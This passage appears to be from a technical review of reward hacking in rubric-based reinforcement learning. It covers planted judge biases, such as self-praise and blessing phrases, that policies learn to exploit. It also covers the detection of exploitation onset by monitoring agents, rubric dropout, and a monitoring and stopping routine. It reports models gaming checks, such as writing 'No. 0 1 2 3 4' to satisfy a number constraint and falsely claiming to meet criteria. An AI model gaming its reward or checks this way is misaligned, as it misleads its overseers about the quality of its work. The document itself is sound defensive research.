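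In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, when the panel's reward also stopped rising, but the verifier's own reward kept rising almost to the end. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points, so stopping at the gap's peak was better, but only slightly.

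The signal shows whether the policy is still learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the end, yet judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the original model.

It may also work less well for instruction following. The medical rubrics contained much that the prompts didn't, and even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubrics and 0.25 without them. A rubric for a request to list ten to fifteen family-friendly songs mostly repeats the request, so adding it to the system prompt may barely change the answers, and the gap would be close to zero from the start.

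### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins or which weakness in the verifier caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known weakness themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, computes the reward from two judges:

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \, b$$

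The first judge scores the response against its rubric as usual. The second returns b = 1 if the response has a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus for that feature is α, normally 0.5. The team tested four features: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. It recorded the two scores separately, so it could see when the policy began to earn the bonus instead of improving its answers.

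The team trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, the instruction-following data from VerIF. Exploitation emerged in six of the eight runs. They defined its onset as the first step where the bonus had clearly made the reward diverge from the clean score and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. To predict the onset, they used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one.

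| Data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Exploitation started later when the feature was more common in poor responses. This makes sense because training on the clean score at first makes such a feature rarer. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but a run that looks healthy at step 300 may still go wrong at step 460.

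Once exploitation started, the exploited feature usually spread fast, becoming at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for Qwen3-4B to write. When the team asked for each feature directly, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

The VerInstruct runs give direct evidence of harm to instruction following. The untrained model scored 31.7% on IFBench, and training without a planted bias raised the score to 33.3%. Training with the word or layout bias lowered it to 27.3%, and training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7%. Arena-Hard, a general chat test, would not have revealed the problem, since the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the untrained model 10.3.

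### Finding the onset from training logs

The known onsets also let the team test whether a language-model agent could find them. The agent receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall scores from the training log, but it doesn't see the separate clean scores and isn't told what the bias is. It compares early and late responses, guesses what has changed, and writes code to count how often the suspected feature appears. It then narrows down the step at which the feature's frequency began to rise sharply.

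The best version's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Its largest error was 82 steps, for the fixed layout, where the onset was uncertain by more than 140 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had an average error of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model it used. Simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation failed to detect three of the six cases, probably because a single cheerful or self-praising response looks harmless without earlier responses for comparison.

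These results are encouraging, but they come from an easy version of the task. Each run had one planted bias with a large bonus, whereas a real verifier has many small weaknesses that interact. The comparison also covers only runs where exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate on healthy runs.

### Hiding random criteria

Shan and Shao describe exploitation as overfitting to a single fixed rubric. Neural networks overfit in a similar way, and a common remedy is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, apply the same idea to criteria:

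1. For each prompt at each training step, drop a random share of the criteria, such as half, but keep at least three.
2. Score all 16 responses to that prompt on the remaining criteria, so that the comparison between them stays fair.
3. Calculate the GRPO advantages as usual, and draw a new selection at the next step.
4. Use the full rubric for every evaluation.

The verifier still grades every criterion in one call, so the method costs nothing extra.

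Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary, which satisfies a criterion such as "well-organized" on any prompt. With a fixed rubric, the trick earns reward at every step. With half the criteria hidden, it earns reward only about half the time. The same is true of honest improvements, however, so on average dropout doesn't favour one over the other. What differs is the noise. If each criterion has a probability f of being dropped, the variance that dropout adds to a response's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is:

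$$\text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Here δ is the response's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. Suppose all weights equal 1, and compare two responses from different groups. One passes a single criterion that only 20% of its group passes, so δ is 0.8. The other passes four criteria that 80% of its group passes, so δ is 0.2 for each. Both score 0.8 above their group's average in total, but with f at 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for gains that depend on one criterion, which should slow the policy's learning of shortcuts that exploit a single criterion.

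Yang and colleagues call this motivation rather than an established mechanism, and their caution is justified. This formula treats a difficult, essential criterion, such as keeping the sick crew members' names out of a memo, the same way as a shortcut, so dropout should also slow the policy's progress on that criterion.

### What Rubric Dropout achieved

The team trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the models' responses to prompts from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

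The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

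The science results are fairly convincing, but the medical gains could easily be due to chance. When the team repeated the medical dropout run for the 4-billion-parameter policy with half the criteria hidden, it scored 23.1, about the same as the run without dropout. Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score to 27.7, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to define a good answer.

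Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout hid half the criteria. The policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, while the one trained with dropout averaged 57.4 late in training. A developer who can detect the peak therefore gains far more by stopping there than by adding dropout and continuing to train.

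A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria together. If ordinary dropout independently drops each of two nearly identical criteria with 50% probability, it removes both only 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same trick. Block Dropout removes both half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, although the largest gain came from comparing it with the weak repeat run.

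All these experiments used a weighted fractional reward. Under an all-or-nothing reward like RIFL's, a response that broke one of eight instructions would earn full reward instead of none whenever dropout hid that criterion, which is half the time if half the criteria are dropped.

### Evidence from instruction following and conversations

The most detailed measurements of exploitation come from medical and science questions, where rubrics contain many facts that the prompt doesn't mention. For instruction following, the closest evidence besides CHERRL comes from training on programmatic checks. Yoon and colleagues looked at prompts where a policy failed the checks before training and passed them afterwards, much as Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria. Answer quality on these prompts fell by an average of 2.05 points on a 10-point scale.

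The same problem affects released models. All three OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues examined met more constraints after reinforcement learning but gave worse answers. In another of their examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, and it passed the check by writing "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

No published study seems to have measured how policies exploit rubric rewards in multi-turn or system-prompt tasks. In the closest study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a preference model as the reward. They trained a model to act as a counsellor, first on single replies to stored conversations and then in live conversations with a simulated patient. In the first setting, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The model still exploited the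 reward when it was trained over several turns.

Their remedy could also work for rubrics. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for at most one of them. On a test of counselling quality, the policy trained with the preference model alone peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while the one trained with added penalties averaged 3.84 late in training.

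A policy may well have more opportunities to exploit the reward in multi-turn conversations. To check whether a response follows a rule from eight turns ago, the verifier has to find that rule, and verifiers tend to be less accurate on long texts. A developer could test this by measuring the exploitation rate separately for single requests, instructions carried over from earlier turns, and system prompts.

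### A monitoring routine

A developer can catch most of these problems by setting aside about 300 prompts before training and running the same checks on the policy's responses to them about every 25 steps.

1. **Use a second judge from another model family.** It should grade the responses with the full rubric. A judge with a constant bias will give scores that are always too high or too low, but that bias can't make its scores fall while the verifier's rise, so the direction matters more than the level. If each training step takes 512 verifier calls, as in VerIF, grading 300 responses adds about 2% to the number of calls. With a judge that costs 20 times as much per call, it adds nearly half to the bill, and checking every 50 steps would halve that.

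2. **Compare responses without the rubric.** At least two judges should choose between the current policy's response and the original model's, in both orders, without knowing which is which. These comparisons can reveal padding and factual errors. They are a poor test of whether a response follows every instruction, as the MultiChallenge results for judges without a specific question showed.

3. **Track length and repeated phrases.** Length can move in either direction. It nearly tripled in the medical run with the strong verifier, but a response can also pass a programmatic check with almost no text, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's five numbers did. A simple search for phrases such as "meets the criteria" would have exposed the false claims in the science run. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds trip wires, which are prompts designed to tempt the policy into a known trick, such as copying a title placeholder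 instead of writing a title. They play no part in the reward, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid them.

4. **Read the highest-scoring responses.** Training reinforces these most, and *Chasing the Tail* concludes that errors in the reward matter most among them.

A simple stopping rule is to end training when the second judge's score has stayed below its best for three checks in a row while the training reward keeps rising, and then to go back to the best checkpoint. The HealthBench scores from Mahmoud and colleagues' two medical runs show how this would work with a check every 50 steps:

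| Step | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 27.5 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 27.7 |
| Strong verifier | 28.5 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 31.7 | 31.9 | 31.3 | 31.6 |

The rule would have stopped the first run at step 350 and restored the policy from step 200, but it would have let the second run finish. The best score from many checks is partly luck, so the developer should measure the chosen policy again on new prompts.

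The second run also shows why the rule needs the comparisons without a rubric. Its HealthBench score did not drop, but the judges without a rubric preferred the original model. When those judges start to prefer the original model while the policy's rubric score is still rising, the developer should pause training and repair the rubric. Adversarial repair, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), or criteria drawn from the policy's latest responses can help. A more accurate verifier would only enforce the same incomplete rubric more strictly.
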